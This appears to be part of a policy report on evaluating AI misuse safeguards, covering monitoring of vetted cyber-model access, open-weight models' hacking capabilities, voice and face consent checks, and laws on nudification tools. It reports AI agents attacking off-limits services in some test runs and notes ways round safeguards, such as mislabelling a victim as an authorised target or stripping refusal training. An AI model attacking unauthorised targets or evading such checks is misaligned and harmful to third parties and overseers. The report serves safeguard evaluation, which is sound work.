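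**Monitoring after admission** matters because an honest applicant can later misuse the model or lose control of their account. Testers could run suspicious sessions against their own networks and measure how many the company notices and how quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of AISI's range took a little over five hours, so an alert the next morning could come too late. Testers should also run ordinary penetration tests to see how often the monitors interrupt legitimate work. Customers who ask OpenAI not to keep their data must turn on a feature called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

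An agent can attack the wrong target even when its user is honest. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a difficult task and surrounding it with services that are easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them. The result is reassuring about accidents, but a malicious user could describe the victim as an authorised target.

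OpenAI also tests safeguards against past incidents, and says the results suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Replaying known incidents is an easy way to catch old weaknesses, but the developer already knows what to look for, so a good result is only weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in the next incident.

Evaluations also need to check whether vetted access helps defenders. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. The number that companies have fixed would be a better measure, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install the repair. It would also help to know how many vulnerabilities an older, public model would have found.

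### Why open-weight models escape these controls

A company can vet people only if they need to get access through it, and users of open-weight models don't. AISI adds that these users can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Companies that host open-weight models could still vet their customers, but those customers would be free to run the model elsewhere.

A refusal test of an open-weight model applies only to the version its developer released. To judge the risk, an evaluator needs to test the model's capabilities with the safeguards removed and find out how far it is behind the best closed models. That gap gives defenders some time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools with no restrictions.

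In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in computer security, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open-weight model to a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's individual hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On AISI's simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

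If the same gap held for later models, an open-weight model would match OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large improvements that closed models made in the spring. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

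*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute and its American counterpart evaluated Moonshot AI's model in July, days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, which is unlikely to deter criminals.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
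|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run code of the model's choice, out of 41 | Not given here | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, which fits the estimated gap.

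Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, whereas the institutes had to disable the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, though the two versions use different flaws, so the scores aren't directly comparable. For an attacker who can't get vetted access, a weaker model that complies may therefore be more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

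Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

### Checking consent for a face or voice

For deepfakes, the equivalent of vetting is checking that the person being imitated has consented. Before cloning a voice, a service can ask the speaker to record a statement of consent and compare it with the recordings to be used for the clone. Sora 2 let people register their face and voice with a short recording and choose who could use them in videos.

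Such checks also produce two kinds of error. A service may accept someone who is posing as the speaker, or reject the real speaker because they have a cold, a speech impairment or a poor microphone. An evaluator could ask volunteers to try registering as themselves and, with consent, as each other, then report both error rates. The sample should include relatives with similar voices, since a family member may have a motive to impersonate the speaker and plenty of recordings to use.

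Even when the match is correct, the person may have agreed to only some uses of their voice. For example, they may let a publisher clone it for one audiobook but not for adverts or phone calls. The evaluator should check whether the service enforces those limits, whether people can withdraw their consent, and how soon the clone stops working when they do. The service has little control over where clips go after users download them. The evaluator should also check whether a child can register.

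Consent checks offer no protection when a tool's makers don't want to include them, as with undressing apps and many open-weight image models. Legislators have tried different ways of regulating these tools.

### Laws on tools and on images

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, an addition to its AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament's description of the agreed text, companies may not sell systems that are designed to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that lack reasonable measures to prevent this. A general image editor without such measures can therefore break the rule even if nobody designed it for abuse.

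For a general-purpose image editor, an evaluator would run a test like the one Reuters ran on Grok, using pictures of consenting adults and covering every public version of the product. The test would include harmless edits to check that the company had not simply blocked all pictures of people. To judge whether the company's measures were "reasonable", regulators will probably need to consider the number of attempts as well as the failure rate, because a 2% failure rate might be tolerable for a small service but produce thousands of victims on a large one.

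Counting refusals is pointless for apps designed for abuse. An evaluator would instead count how many of these apps people in the EU can still find through app stores, search engines and advertisements, and how many victims report new images. Some developers may move abroad or change their names. The AI Act largely exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes such images at home with an open-weight model is mostly a matter for national criminal law.

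In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 regulates intimate images rather than the tools used to make them. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' material have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

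An evaluator would measure how many valid requests lead to removal in time, how long the slowest removals take, and how often the same image returns. Organisations that support victims could supply dates from real cases, so evaluators wouldn't have to create new abusive images for a test. The evaluator would also need to check for lawful material that platforms removed by mistake. Before the law passed, digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could use false requests to silence others, and platforms rushing to remove material have little reason to investigate each request.

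Even perfect compliance with the 48-hour rule would not prevent all harm, because a fake can reach everyone at a school in an afternoon and the rule does not apply to an image that someone makes but does not share. England and Wales have made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. Police statistics will be a poor measure of that law's effect because they miss victims who never learn that the image exists. An annual anonymous survey of victims and users would better show whether fewer people are making these images.
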